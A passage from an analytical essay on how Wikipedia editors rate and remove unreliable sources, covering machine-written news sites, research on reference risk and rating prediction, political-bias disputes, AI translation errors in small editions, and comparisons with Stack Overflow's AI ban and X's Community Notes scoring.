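| Site | References | Hours to check | Daily views of the articles citing it | References for statements about living people |
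|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 600 | 50 | 3,000 | 12 |
| Technology news | 60 | 5 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Celebrity gossip | 24 | 2 | 9,000 | 20 |

Editors who prioritize by number of references start with the sports site and spend 50 hours on articles that few people read. Those who prioritize by readership start with the technology site, and those who prioritize statements about living people start with the gossip site. Checking the technology and gossip sites takes seven hours in total and covers 94% of the daily views and 20 of the 32 statements about living people.

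Editors could do better still by sorting the references instead of the sites. They should start with all 32 statements about living people, including the 12 from the sports site, because a false accusation can hurt somebody even if few people read the article. Checking these would take less than three hours. Editors could then check the rest in order of readership. A program can collect page views and find most biographies of living people, but someone still has to look for statements about living people in other articles.

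Volunteers who work through one site at a time learn what that site copies and where to find the originals. Once they have removed the last bad reference to it, they can blacklist the site without hindering anyone repairing the articles that cite it. "Thirty-one sites in 31 days" is also easier to organise and explain than a ranking of 30,000 footnotes.

Contributors keep adding such references every day, according to Truong. Many probably do so in good faith, since the sites look like ordinary news and have a large audience. The audience-measurement company Médiamétrie found that the 250 most visited sites reached nearly 40% of the French population in April 2026, up from 25% six months earlier. If Wikipedia articles cite 11% of the sites that Next adds to its list, the list will gain well over 100 cited sites a month, compared with the 31 that volunteers plan to clear.

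The clean-up therefore can't keep up unless something also stops people adding new references. Blocking individual contributors, which the English guideline suggests trying before the blacklist, would do little if thousands of well-meaning people each add one link. Blocking the sites would help more, but operators often move to new web addresses when someone exposes them. Manach kept his full list secret in 2025 partly for this reason, whereas anyone can read Wikipedia's blacklist. If his list were public too, a publisher that Next had listed by mistake could at least see the entry and appeal.

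The partners plan to use a targeted moderation tool. For sites that once had real journalists, a warning would be better than a block, because editors could still cite articles published before the sites were automated. Blocking a site that was automated from the start would do little harm, because it has no such articles.

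## Measuring whether the process finds bad sources

Wikipedia's editors have rated hundreds of publications and removed many citations, but those totals don't show what share of bad sources they have found. Finding fifty bad publications, for example, would be a poor result if there were six thousand.

Judging the process requires measuring four things. Researchers have mostly studied the fourth and one part of the first.

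| What to measure | The question | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | How long do editors take to act on a source after it becomes unreliable? | How quickly editors remove citations once they have rated the source |
| Share of bad sources caught | How many of the bad sources that articles cite have editors identified? | No direct measurement |
| Share of good sources wrongly rejected | How many reliable sources have editors rated unreliable? | No direct measurement, only comparisons with other organisations' ratings |
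| Effect on articles | Do articles end up citing fewer bad sources? | Trends from 2010 to 2020 |

The two shares are hard to measure because somebody would first need to know which sources are bad without relying on Wikipedia's own ratings.

Delay includes the time it takes for someone to notice the problem, for editors to agree on a rating, for somebody to add it to the perennial sources list, and for others to deal with the citations. Even adding a source to the list can take years. According to Wikipedia's perennial sources talk page (*Reliable sources/Perennial sources/Archive 11*), editors held an RfC on the magazine *Skeptical Inquirer* in 2022, but nobody put the result on the list until March 2025. The time before anyone notices is the hardest part to measure. For CNET, it is known only because journalists established when the AI articles began.

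### Citations before and after the list

To measure the effect on articles, Baigutanova and colleagues defined two scores. The first, reference need, is the share of sentences needing a citation that don't have one. A machine-learning model identifies which sentences need a citation, for example because they contain statistics. An article with 40 such sentences, 30 of them cited, scores 25%.

Reference risk is the share of an article's citations that point to deprecated or blacklisted sources. An article with 50 citations, one of them to a deprecated tabloid, scores 2%. Sources that editors rate generally unreliable don't count towards the score, so only 54 of the 356 web domains on the list in September 2021 counted.

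The researchers calculated both scores for about 3.2 million saved versions of 20,000 randomly chosen articles and 23.8 million versions of the 10,000 most-viewed articles, covering 2010 to 2020. Reference need fell by about 20 percentage points, and by the end more than 60% of the sentences that needed a citation had one. Reference risk stayed below 1% throughout. In the random articles, it began to fall in 2018, the year the list started. It began to fall in the most-viewed articles in 2016, so the list can't have caused the first two years of that decline.

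A comparison with an outside list is better evidence that the ratings matter. Before 2018, 0.95% of articles cited at least one of the 54 risky domains, and by March 2022 0.17% did. Over the same period, the share of articles citing any of 791 sites on an outside list of misleading and satirical news stayed at 0.65%. If editors had become stricter about dubious websites in general, both figures should have fallen. Instead, they seem to have removed citations to the sources they had rated but not to the others. Editors rated those 54 domains because people were already arguing about them, though, so some of the drop might have happened without the ratings.

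Editors also removed citations faster once they had deprecated or blacklisted a source. The median time before a citation was removed fell from 146 days in the year before the classification to 45 days in the year after. The researchers left out the British tabloids the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun* because editors had discussed their status several times. The medians also cover only citations that were eventually removed, and some stay for years. In May 2025 an editor pointed out on the perennial sources talk page that a 2022 request to remove 3,141 citations to the blacklisted site filmreference.com seemed to have had no effect.

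The odds that reference risk fell over the decade were 9.61 times as high for a most-viewed article as for a random one. This ratio overstates how much more carefully popular articles are maintained, because an article that never cited a risky source can't improve and is counted as a failure. Popular articles are longer and more likely to have had a risky source to remove. Still, none of the ten most-viewed articles in each subject category cited a risky source. Biographies, which make up about 30% of Wikipedia, were among the articles with the highest risk.

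Neither score involves opening the cited work, so both are poor guides to AI-generated text. In most of the AI-generated student articles that Wiki Education checked, nearly every cited sentence failed verification, but the cited works were usually real and relevant. Those footnotes would have lowered reference need without raising reference risk. Wikipedia could therefore gain many such articles and appear to improve on both scores. Citations to a machine-written news site also don't raise reference risk until editors deprecate or blacklist the site. Readers are unlikely to notice either problem, since only about 0.3% of page visitors click on a citation.

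### Predicting a rating from how editors treat a source

If editors treat good and bad sources differently, their edits should contain clues about which is which. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2024) tested this idea. Its model uses only the record of who added and removed links to a web domain and when, not the text of the source or the article.

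The researchers collected the full edit histories of 84,027 English articles on climate change, COVID-19, biology, history and media, along with the versions of those articles in other languages. For each domain they calculated 52 features of three kinds:

- how many articles cite the domain;
- how long links to it survive, measured in days or in later edits;
- how many people added or removed it, and whether they had registered accounts.

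One survival feature is the share of days a domain has been in an article since an editor first added it. If an editor first added the domain 100 days ago and it was missing for 20 of those days, the share is 80%.

They then trained a model to distinguish domains rated generally reliable from those rated generally unreliable, deprecated or blacklisted, leaving out domains with no consensus. To test the model, they hid one domain's rating, trained on all the others and had it predict the hidden rating. They repeated this for every domain. The table gives the results for English.

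| Articles | Rated domains | Unreliable domains identified | Reliable domains wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 281 | 83% | 20% |
| COVID-19 | 261 | 85% | 9% |
| Biology | 244 | 80% | 19% |
| History | 259 | 69% | 17% |
| Media | 322 | 84% | 18% |
| All five topics | 393 | 82% | 15% |

These percentages measure how well the model reproduces editors' ratings, not how many bad sources editors find. In the climate articles, the most useful feature was how often a registered editor made the final removal of a domain. When registered editors made most of these removals, the domain was more likely to have a bad rating. Domains that stayed in articles for a long time were more likely to have a good rating.

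Some of the model's errors reflect how editors use a source in practice. It classed ResearchGate, a site where academics upload their papers, as reliable, although the list rates it unreliable because nobody there reviews the uploads. Editors often link to it for free copies of paywalled papers, which may have passed peer review. The model's good score for Sixth Tone also counted as an error, but editors accept this Chinese magazine for culture and not for politics, a rating that a single label can't represent. Science-Based Medicine, which editors rate generally reliable, got a low score in the biology articles because editors of those articles treated it like an unreliable source.

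The model's success is partly circular, because the data it uses to predict whether editors deprecated a source includes the warnings and removals that followed the deprecation. When D'Ignazi and colleagues used only edits from before July 2018, when the list came into use, the model was noticeably less accurate, though its predictions were still useful. That result is probably a better guide to how well the model would do on a source nobody has rated.

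The model would also raise many false alarms if editors used it to search for bad sources. Suppose 5% of unlisted sources are bad and the model makes errors at the same rates as in the all-topic test. By the same calculation as for AI detectors, only about 22% of its flags would be right. New sites are another problem because they have little history. The machine-written French sites that Wikipedia cites average about 14 references each, and many of those references may be recent. The researchers also warn that the model may undervalue good specialist sources because they appear in few articles.

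Both studies treat the community's ratings as correct. If editors had unfairly deprecated a good newspaper, citing it would raise an article's reference risk, and a model that predicted the bad rating would be scored as correct. D'Ignazi and colleagues also tried ratings from an outside website, Media Bias/Fact Check, and the model did much worse. It identified 55% of the low-credibility sources, and only 32% of its flags were right. The two sets of ratings agree only weakly, and Wikipedia's editors rate Media Bias/Fact Check as generally unreliable, so the result doesn't show which set is more accurate.

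The data are also mostly from before AI text became common. The reference scores end in 2020, the ratings date from March 2023, and the edit histories run until early 2024, little more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

### How many articles the list reaches

*A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues, 2023) found that only 23% of English articles cite any source on the list, using the 1,156 domains listed in May 2023. The earlier study had found 20.1% with only 356 domains. Tripling the number of domains added less than three percentage points, presumably because editors had already rated the most cited sources.

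Even 23% may overstate the list's reach, because an article that cites the *New York Times* once and thirty unlisted websites counts as reached.

A source may be missing from the list because nobody disputes it, but some omissions are harder to justify. In April 2025, an editor was surprised to find no entry for Encyclopedia.com, which republishes other reference works. More than 1,000 articles used it, and the noticeboard's archives contained several discussions of it.

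Outside ratings don't fill the gap either. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* describes a study in which Yang and Colavizza tried to match 29 million Wikipedia citations with existing ratings of news media. They found a political rating for 16.6% of the citations and a reliability rating for 10.4%.

### When many judges are better than one

Groups of editors rate sources, and a group can be much more accurate than its members. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the conditions for this in 1785. Each member must be right more often than wrong, and their mistakes must be independent, so that one person's error doesn't make the others more likely to err.

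Suppose *n* editors, an odd number, each judge a source correctly with probability *p*. The probability that the majority is right is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* editors from *n*. With 11 editors who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time.

Now suppose that half the time all 11 rely on the same press report, which is also right 70% of the time. In those cases the group is no more accurate than one person, so its overall accuracy is the average of 70% and 92%, or about 81%.

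| Editors | Majority right if all judge independently | Majority right if all follow one report half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 85% |

When editors rely on the same evidence, adding 90 editors to a discussion of 11 raises accuracy by only four percentage points. Adding editors lowers accuracy if most of them are misinformed. If each editor is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time.

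Relying on the same report can help a group of editors if the report is accurate. If it is right 95% of the time, following it half the time raises the group's accuracy to about 94%. In the Red Ventures discussion, editors did well to rely on reporters who had seen leaked messages. The risk of error is greater when everyone repeats one weak article. Editors could reduce that risk by each checking different articles from the publication under discussion.

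Real discussions also differ from the calculation because editors influence each other. One editor who finds an invented quotation can change everyone's mind, but so can a confident editor who is wrong. The 70% is also an assumption, so the table shows the value of independence but not how often Wikipedia's ratings are right.

One person's mistake is more likely to affect the outcome of a small discussion. In September 2024 the editor Levivich complained on the talk page that two or three people disagreeing once or twice could put a source on the list. Levivich proposed requiring at least three discussions within the past ten years, with at least five people commenting on reliability in each.

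Aquillion objected that many once-reliable sources had declined sharply and that waiting for more discussions would only harm editors' ability to deal with them. Levivich withdrew the proposal after two days. Stricter requirements would probably mean fewer good sources are wrongly rejected, but readers of the list would also wait longer to learn about a bad one. That delay seems the bigger problem with a content farm, because it can be replaced next month. A wrong rating for a national newspaper affects far more articles, so a larger discussion is worth the wait.

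Evidence against a source can be plentiful but irrelevant to its reliability, as a dispute over the German tabloid *Bild* shows. In December 2024 Alaexis asked why the list rated *Bild* unreliable after three discussions with only a few participants. Hemiauchenia quoted a *Foreign Policy* article reporting that the German Press Council had reprimanded *Bild* 26 times in 2021. Alaexis replied that violations of personal privacy have no bearing on reliability. This was a fair objection to counting those violations, but the article also criticised *Bild*'s coverage of vaccines. Hemiauchenia then opened an RfC so that more people could consider the question.

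### The charge of political bias

A larger group can average out scattered mistakes but not mistakes that its members share. Critics on the right say the list reflects shared mistakes. In their view, editors wrongly reject more good sources on the right than on the left, and are slower to reject bad ones on the left.

Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, calls the list "ideologically one-sided" in *Abolish source blacklists*. Editors have deprecated Breitbart News, the Daily Caller and the *Epoch Times*, and rate the *New York Post* and much of Fox News generally unreliable. They rate CNN, MSNBC and the left-wing magazines *The Nation* and *Mother Jones* generally reliable.

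*How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda* (Rindsberg, 2024) compares Wikipedia's ratings of similar outlets. Wikipedia rates the *New York Post*, a right-leaning tabloid, as generally unreliable and its left-leaning rival, the *Daily News*, as generally reliable. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gets "no consensus", a better rating than most conservative American media get. These differences justify a closer look but don't establish bias, because two tabloids can differ in how often they publish falsehoods, and the comparison doesn't include a count of their errors.

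Sanger also argues that the ratings keep out true stories until mainstream outlets accept them, and gives the reporting on Hunter Biden's laptop as an example. He would abolish the list and let editors cite many more outlets, attributing controversial views to whoever holds them. This would bring some true stories into Wikipedia sooner, but it would also let in false ones. Readers would have to tell the true stories from the false, though almost no readers open the sources.

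In *Re-righting Wikipedia*, the editor Newslinger (2020) agreed that editors had deprecated more right-wing sources than left-wing ones, but attributed this to the American media. Newslinger argued that people try to cite popular websites, and that the popular unreliable ones were mostly on the right. In December 2018, Breitbart ranked 253rd in web traffic, while AlterNet, the most popular comparable site on the left, ranked 14,007th.

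Newslinger listed the 29 sources with the lowest reliability scores from Ad Fontes Media, a company that rates news outlets. Of these, 22 were far to the right and five were far to the left. Editors had deprecated or blacklisted seven of the 22 on the right (32%) and one of the five on the left (20%). With only five sources on the left, that difference could easily be due to chance.

In the comments, Vitreous humour made a better argument that the process was biased. Newslinger's table stopped at a score of 24, but editors had deprecated Breitbart (28.60) and the *Daily Mail* (31.17). They had discussed AlterNet, which scored only 23.16, and decided not to deprecate it. They had also left the feminist site Jezebel (26.25) usable in some contexts. All four sources had come up at the noticeboard, so popularity alone couldn't explain why editors treated them differently.

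Another editor, Headbomb, replied that ratings depend on how people use a source, and that contributors had used Breitbart to present falsehoods as fact but cited Jezebel mostly for opinions. This is a plausible reason for stricter measures against Breitbart, but it also means that a rating partly measures how much trouble a source has caused on Wikipedia, so two equally inaccurate publications can get different ratings. Neither side had a neutral measure of reliability, and another participant noted that Ad Fontes scores carry no weight in Wikipedia's decisions.

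Studies of citations find some political lean but don't test the ratings directly. PsyPost's *Wikipedia's news sources show a moderate liberal leaning* reports Yang and Colavizza's finding that citations leaned moderately liberal overall, with no simple connection to reliability. Sources rated "high" for reliability leaned liberal, while those rated "very high" and those with the two lowest ratings leaned conservative. As The Signpost's *Recent research* (2023) explains, the researchers estimated an outlet's politics from its Facebook followers, an indirect measure of what it prints.

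An often-cited 2024 analysis by David Rozado measured the tone of Wikipedia articles. According to AllSides, a company that rates media bias, the analysis found that Wikipedia associates right-of-center public figures with more negative sentiment than left-wing ones. Rozado took most of the names from outside lists to avoid choosing convenient examples, but The Signpost (2024) objected that he seemed not to have checked the automated method against human raters. Even if the result is right, it doesn't show whether editors judge sources fairly.

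A direct test would compare error rates. Researchers could take the same number of news articles at random from the *New York Post* and the *Daily News*, remove anything that identifies the newspaper, and have fact-checkers with different politics examine them. If the number of serious errors was no higher in the *Post* than in the *Daily News*, the critics would be right about that pair. Repeating this for twenty or thirty pairs would show whether there is a pattern.

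### Pressure and coordinated participation

Members of a group are also more likely to share mistakes if people with other views stay away. Sanger says that most conservatives who worked on political topics have left Wikipedia because editors kept rejecting their sources. He gives no count, but the effect would matter even if he is only partly right. *Recommended Practices* cites research in which editors with mixed political views debated more constructively and produced better articles. The researchers sent a survey to 500 editors and got 118 replies. They studied articles rather than source ratings, but there is little reason to expect the opposite at the noticeboard.

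Threats can also keep editors out of discussions. After editors deprecated his site, the owner of the Gateway Pundit, a far-right blog, said that "only legal action" would stop them. The Heritage Foundation's reported plan to expose editors' identities was more worrying, because many volunteers write under pseudonyms and have no employer to protect them. Beutler Ink's *Who Gets to Define What's "Reliable" on Wikipedia?* reports that Wikimedia was introducing measures to protect editors from harassment. Nobody can count the editors who stay silent out of fear, because they don't appear in the discussions.

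Coordinated participation makes a few people look like many. Suppose 11 independent editors are discussing a source, and somebody brings in four accounts that all support the wrong rating. The right side then needs eight of the 15 votes, and it wins 57% of the time instead of 92%. Wikipedia's closers weigh arguments, so four empty comments should do less damage than this, but four well-written ones could do more because they might also persuade honest participants.

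Editors look for such accounts, but suspicion can distract from the evidence. In the discussion of Newslinger's article, Bilorv suggested that Vitreous humour was someone's second account, which the rules don't allow in that kind of discussion. If so, editors had good reason to discount the account's opinion, but this had no bearing on the reliability scores, which anyone could look up.

A determined group can also take over a community from the inside. D'Ignazi and colleagues cite research by Kharazian and others, who found that a small group of administrators dominated some non-English editions for a time and introduced far-right bias and disinformation. This is harder to do on the English Wikipedia because it has many more editors, but only a small fraction of them discuss sources.

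### What the archives leave out

The noticeboard's archives are unusually good evidence about the cases they contain. Researchers could use them to see when someone first questioned a source, what evidence they brought, how many people replied and how long a decision took. They could also find decisions that never reached the list. In February 2025, for example, an editor pointed out that an old RfC on the Hong Kong newspaper *Wen Wei Po* had reached a clear consensus but still had no entry.

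Researchers can't use the archives to count the bad sources that nobody questioned. Headbomb described the noticeboard as a place that "reacts to usage" and "does not anticipate it". A machine-written site may be cited in fifty articles for years without anyone posting about it. Finding no posts about a site may therefore mean either that it is excellent or that nobody has checked it.

What editors notice also depends partly on luck. In March 2025 an editor reported that an AI content farm had bought kotaku.com.au, the former address of the Australian edition of the video game site Kotaku. Old citations to the real publication now led to the content farm. Another editor suggested replacing the links with archived copies. Checking Kotaku's rating would not have revealed the problem, because the rating covered the publication rather than the new owner of its address.

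The noticeboard archives also omit some successes, so counting only those discussions would understate how many bad sources editors catch. An editor who recognises a content farm and replaces the citation leaves a record in that article's history but has no reason to post at the noticeboard.

A random sample would give a better estimate. Researchers could choose 2,000 websites at random from all those that Wikipedia cites and investigate each one without looking at its rating. If 40 were machine-written and editors had already questioned six of them, editors would have caught 15%. With only 40 such sites, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7% to 29%, but even that range would be more informative than the number of sources on the list. The same sample would show how many good sources editors had wrongly rejected.

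Comparing two separate searches would take less work. Suppose editors who had never seen Next's list found 100 machine-written French sites, and 70 of them were on it. The editors could then estimate that Next had found roughly 70% of all such sites. That estimate would probably be too high, because sites that are easy for one group to spot are usually easy for the other.

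## How other language editions and other communities do it

Most of the evidence so far comes from the English Wikipedia, which has the largest community of any edition and the longest list of rated sources. Other communities deal with AI text under different rules, often with far fewer people. Besides the smaller Wikipedias, three useful comparisons are Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers; Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on the social network X; and Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia.

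| Community | What it judges | Who judges | What record remains | How AI text gets past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Publications and individual statements | Volunteers, by discussion | Public archives with reasons | Nobody opens the cited work |
| Small Wikipedias | Mostly whole articles | A few volunteers, sometimes one | Page histories | Nobody has time to check translations |
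| Stack Overflow | Answers | Voters and moderators | Public votes, but a secret list of signs of AI | Wrong answers look right |
| Community Notes | Short notes on posts | Raters who usually disagree | Published notes and ratings | X allows AI writers, and raters may not open the links |
| Grokipedia | Its own text and sources | An AI model | A log of changes for some articles | All of it is AI text |

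### Source lists in other languages

Each language edition of Wikipedia makes its own rules, so the English edition's source ratings don't bind editors of the French or Swahili editions. According to Baigutanova and colleagues, 12 of more than 300 editions had a perennial sources list in May 2023, and editors were maintaining only six: the English, Russian, French, Persian, Swedish and Chinese lists. The Persian list had 14 sources. The French list gave no explicit ratings. The French clean-up now under way relies on a list that a news outlet compiled.

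The researchers compared the other three lists with the 1,156 domains on the English one.

| Edition | Articles citing a source on its own list | Articles citing a source on the English list | Domains on its own list | Share of those also on the English list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 5.7% | 11.6% | 60 | 15.0% |
| Chinese | 10.0% | 11.5% | 211 | 17.5% |
| Swedish | 0.8% | 2.4% | 51 | 54.9% |

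Only nine of the 60 Russian domains were also on the English list, so Russian editors had mostly been arguing about different publications. Yet the English list covered twice as many Russian articles as the Russian list. A Russian editor checking a source would often have found an answer only in English, from people who may never have read the publication in Russian.

Baigutanova and colleagues then looked for domains that English editors had deprecated or blacklisted. The Russian, Armenian, Chinese, French and Bulgarian editions cited such domains in more articles than the pattern across 40 large editions would predict. The main cause in Russian and Armenian was the news site Lenta.ru. In Chinese it was the *Epoch Times* and huanqiu.com, a tabloid under the auspices of the Chinese Communist Party. In French it was the content farm City-Data. The *Daily Mail* appeared in 181 editions, six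 years after English editors deprecated it.

Some of these citations are probably oversights, such as those to City-Data, which French editors seem unlikely to defend. The Lenta.ru figure is harder to interpret, because English editors blacklisted only its articles from March 2014 onwards. Counting citations by web domain doesn't distinguish a Lenta.ru report from 2010, which English editors would accept, from one written last year.

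The study also measured whether other editions cite a source in the same articles as the English edition. It used the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of articles that cite the source in both editions divided by the number that cite it in at least one. If 100 English articles and 50 Swedish ones cite a website, and 25 subjects are in both groups, the coefficient is 25/125, or 0.2. Deprecated and blacklisted sources had higher coefficients than reliable ones.

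The researchers suspect that translators copied bad references along with the text. That is plausible, but the data are a single snapshot from February 2023, so they don't show which edition cited a source first. Subject matter could also explain part of the result. Editions can cite the *New York Times* on almost any subject, but a site such as filmreference.com covers a narrow one, so any two editions that cite it will tend to do so in the same articles, even without translation.

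In large editions such as the Russian, Chinese and German ones, under 5% of the pages that cited at least one deprecated or blacklisted domain were translations, compared with 58% in Hebrew and 73% in Uzbek. We can't tell whether translated Uzbek articles have worse sources than the rest without knowing what share of all Uzbek articles are translations. But anyone cleaning up the Uzbek edition's bad sources would mostly be working on translations.

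Baigutanova and colleagues suggest that editions could develop a shared list. A small edition would then benefit from arguments that took English editors years, and it wouldn't need 20 people to discuss each content farm. But the English list reflects what English editors happen to cite. Taylor (2026), in *Cross-language differences in scholarly citation across 36 multilingual Wikipedias*, found that other editions cite 2.3 million research publications that the English one doesn't. A shared list would have to cover local newspapers and publishers that few English editors can read, and editors would disagree about state media.

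I would expect sharing evidence to work better than sharing verdicts.

### The German ban

German editors decided their AI policy by a vote that ended on 15 February 2026, with 208 in favour of a ban and 108 against. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content while other language editions take a softer approach* reports that several opponents wanted a two-thirds majority for such a far-reaching decision. The ban would have missed that threshold by three votes. English editors adopted their own ban on AI-written article text a month later, through a discussion whose outcome was assessed by a closer.

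The German policy covers discussion pages as well as articles. It allows spelling and grammar corrections, research help, and translations that somebody has fully checked. Repeat offenders can lose their accounts permanently, but only if the evidence is very clear. Critics doubted that editors would often have such evidence.

The policy also bars editors from citing outside texts that are recognisably AI-generated. This rule is simpler than the English approach, which leaves room for a machine-written work if a reputable publisher verifiably checked it. According to heise's *German-language Wikipedia considers comprehensive AI ban*, critics objected during the vote to excluding reputable scientific journals, many of which now allow authors to use language models in preparing manuscripts and disclose that use. A strict reading would penalise journals that disclose AI use but not those that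 leave it undisclosed. The word "recognisably" has a similar effect, because careless AI text is easier to recognise than disguised AI text.

### Why small editions are more exposed

Checking a translation takes someone who reads both languages and can open the sources. There is a fair chance that such a person will come across an English article on a French election. There is almost no chance of this in an edition with two active editors, yet a chatbot can produce articles in that edition's language as fast as in English.

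The Greenlandic Wikipedia is an extreme case. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two of them contributed to the edition over two decades. Much of the remaining text was machine-translated, and it was often nonsense. The only active administrator, an academic expert on the language, kept deleting the nonsense. In September 2025 Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the edition, partly because the text could misrepresent the language (Meta-Wiki, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, 2025).

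Other small editions remain open with a lot of such text. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated portions.

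*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) reports a more cautious count. It flagged articles that came from Wikipedia's translation tool or mainly from accounts with names ending in "bot". These made up 44 of 106 articles in Swahili (41.5%), 15% in Hindi, 13% in Vietnamese, and 7% or less in most European editions. The percentages are not error rates, because the translation tool leaves a tag even when someone has carefully corrected its output. Text pasted from a chatbot leaves no such tag.

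Automation in these editions also predates chatbots. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) notes that the Cebuano and Swedish editions contain millions of pages created by programs. Many of these pages are short and follow a template, so readers can tell that a program made them. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) found repeated templates, placeholder articles and text in the wrong language across the non-English editions. These are much easier to spot than a fluent translation with footnotes that nobody has checked.

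AI detectors don't help much with this. The 2024 study describes 57 articles that a leading contributor to the Italian edition had openly translated from French. The detector Binoculars flagged them, but no other tool in the study did. A flag on a translated article may mean that a machine translated a sound human text or that the original was also AI-generated, and editors would treat those cases very differently.

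### What happened with paid AI translation

The best-documented failures come from translations funded by a nonprofit, the Open Knowledge Association (OKA). It has supported about 80 translators, who published 10,000 articles in three years, about half of them in the Spanish and Portuguese editions. Each translator chooses an article, has a model draft the translation, and is supposed to check every statement and citation before publishing.

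Editors on the English Wikipedia started finding errors in OKA's work. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes a draft about the La Bourdonnaye, a French noble family, that cited a page of a book for the family's origin. Lebleu looked up the page and found nothing about the family. In an article on the 1879 French Senate election, whole paragraphs cited material on unrelated subjects. Other translations had swapped sources or contained added sentences with no source.

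These errors were worse than mistranslated words because they added material that the original article didn't contain. The original's footnotes made the additions look already checked, and someone who reads only the translation has little reason to suspect that a reference was changed.

OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, defended the programme in OKA's *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026). In a late 2025 evaluation of 119 articles across ten language pairs, translators changed 27% of the AI-generated text before publishing it. About three-quarters of their corrections dealt with problems the AI had introduced, and the rest addressed weaknesses in the original article. Between 5 and 6% of the errors altered the meaning. Zimmermann concludes that nobody should publish such drafts unreviewed, but that reviewed ones are worth having, since well under 1% of OKA's 10,000 articles were flagged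 for serious problems.

The 1% figure counts only problems that somebody found, and most of the articles may never have been independently checked. Lebleu took the first few translations on a list, to avoid picking only bad cases, and found errors in some of them. That sample is too small to give a reliable error rate, but it suggests that the true rate is well above 1%.

The careful work in the evaluation took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours per article. When OKA had published some 1,500 articles, a job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, with 5 to 20 articles expected weekly, depending on their size. That leaves two to eight hours for each. Zimmermann says that OKA pays by the hour and sets no quota, and that some of the bad cases came from individual translators working unusually fast.

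English editors decided not to ban the programme. A translator who gets four valid warnings within six months for text that fails verification is blocked at the next offence. Other editors may then delete the translator's work unless somebody takes responsibility for it. OKA now tells translators to leave out any sentence whose sources they haven't checked themselves, and is testing a second model that compares the draft with the original.

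These measures depend on someone checking enough footnotes to issue four warnings. The English Wikipedia has volunteers who do this, but many of the editions that most need translated articles do not. Having a second model compare the translation with the original could help those editions, because it needs no local volunteers. It would catch a paragraph that the first model added, but not a false statement already in the original.

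### Stack Overflow judges the answer

On Stack Overflow, programmers ask and answer questions. Readers vote answers up or down, and volunteer moderators remove posts that break the rules. A programmer can often test an answer by running the code, so a source's reputation matters less than it does on Wikipedia.

Stack Overflow banned AI-generated answers on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. Moderators who happened to be present that weekend imposed the ban as a temporary measure. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) attributes the ban to answers that were often wrong, looked as if they might be good, and took almost no effort to post. Users posted thousands of them, and an expert often had to read an answer in detail to find the fault. Voting works badly in that situation because voters who don't know the subject will reward an answer that reads well.

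Moderators therefore acted against the people who posted AI answers, whether or not a particular answer was correct. Wikipedia took a similar approach, presumptive removal, more than three years later.

The policy soon led to a conflict over evidence. In 2023 the company that runs the site stopped moderators from removing most suspected AI posts, and many of them went on strike that June. During the strike, volunteers also switched off a spam-detection system they ran, and users noticed more spam. The two sides reached an agreement on 2 August.

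Under the interim rules that followed, a moderator needed either one strong sign of AI use or several weak ones, and had to be able to explain the decision if staff asked. Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, was willing to publish the list of signs, but moderators asked it not to because people could use the list to disguise AI text. Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, have a public page on signs of AI writing. Secrecy probably keeps the signs useful for longer, but it also means that a suspended user can't check whether the evidence was good and outsiders can't measure how often moderators are wrong.

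As of July 2026, Stack Overflow's ban on AI-generated content covers everything users post except their profiles. It also forbids users from having a model reword answers they wrote themselves, which makes it stricter than English Wikipedia's rule. On its help page, Stack Overflow warns that an AI answer may misrepresent the works it draws on, so it tells people who answer outside their expertise to find and cite trustworthy sources.

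*Unraveling the Impact* tried to measure the ban's effect by comparing changes on Stack Overflow with changes on Reddit over the same period, so that trends affecting both sites would cancel out. The way people wrote answers on Stack Overflow changed after the ban. But the study analysed language and votes, which don't show whether the answers became more accurate.

The larger threat to the site may be that fewer visitors are there to notice bad answers, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Traffic has fallen sharply, probably because programmers now ask an AI assistant inside their editing software. The company has tried an AI "Answer Assistant" on other sites in the network to reduce the number of unanswered questions, according to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*.

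### Community Notes looks for agreement across a divide

On X, volunteers can write a short note that adds context to a misleading post, usually with a link to a source. Other volunteers rate the note, and X shows it to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other have found it helpful.

X doesn't ask raters about their politics. Its published scoring method works out their viewpoints from past ratings, by fitting a simple model to all of them:

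predicted rating = *m* + *g* + *h* + *vs*

Here *m* is the average across all ratings, *g* is how generous the rater is, and *h* is how helpful the note is regardless of viewpoint. The last term, the rater's viewpoint *v* times the note's slant *s*, is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. A note normally needs an *h* of at least 0.40, so support attributed to shared viewpoint in the model doesn't count.

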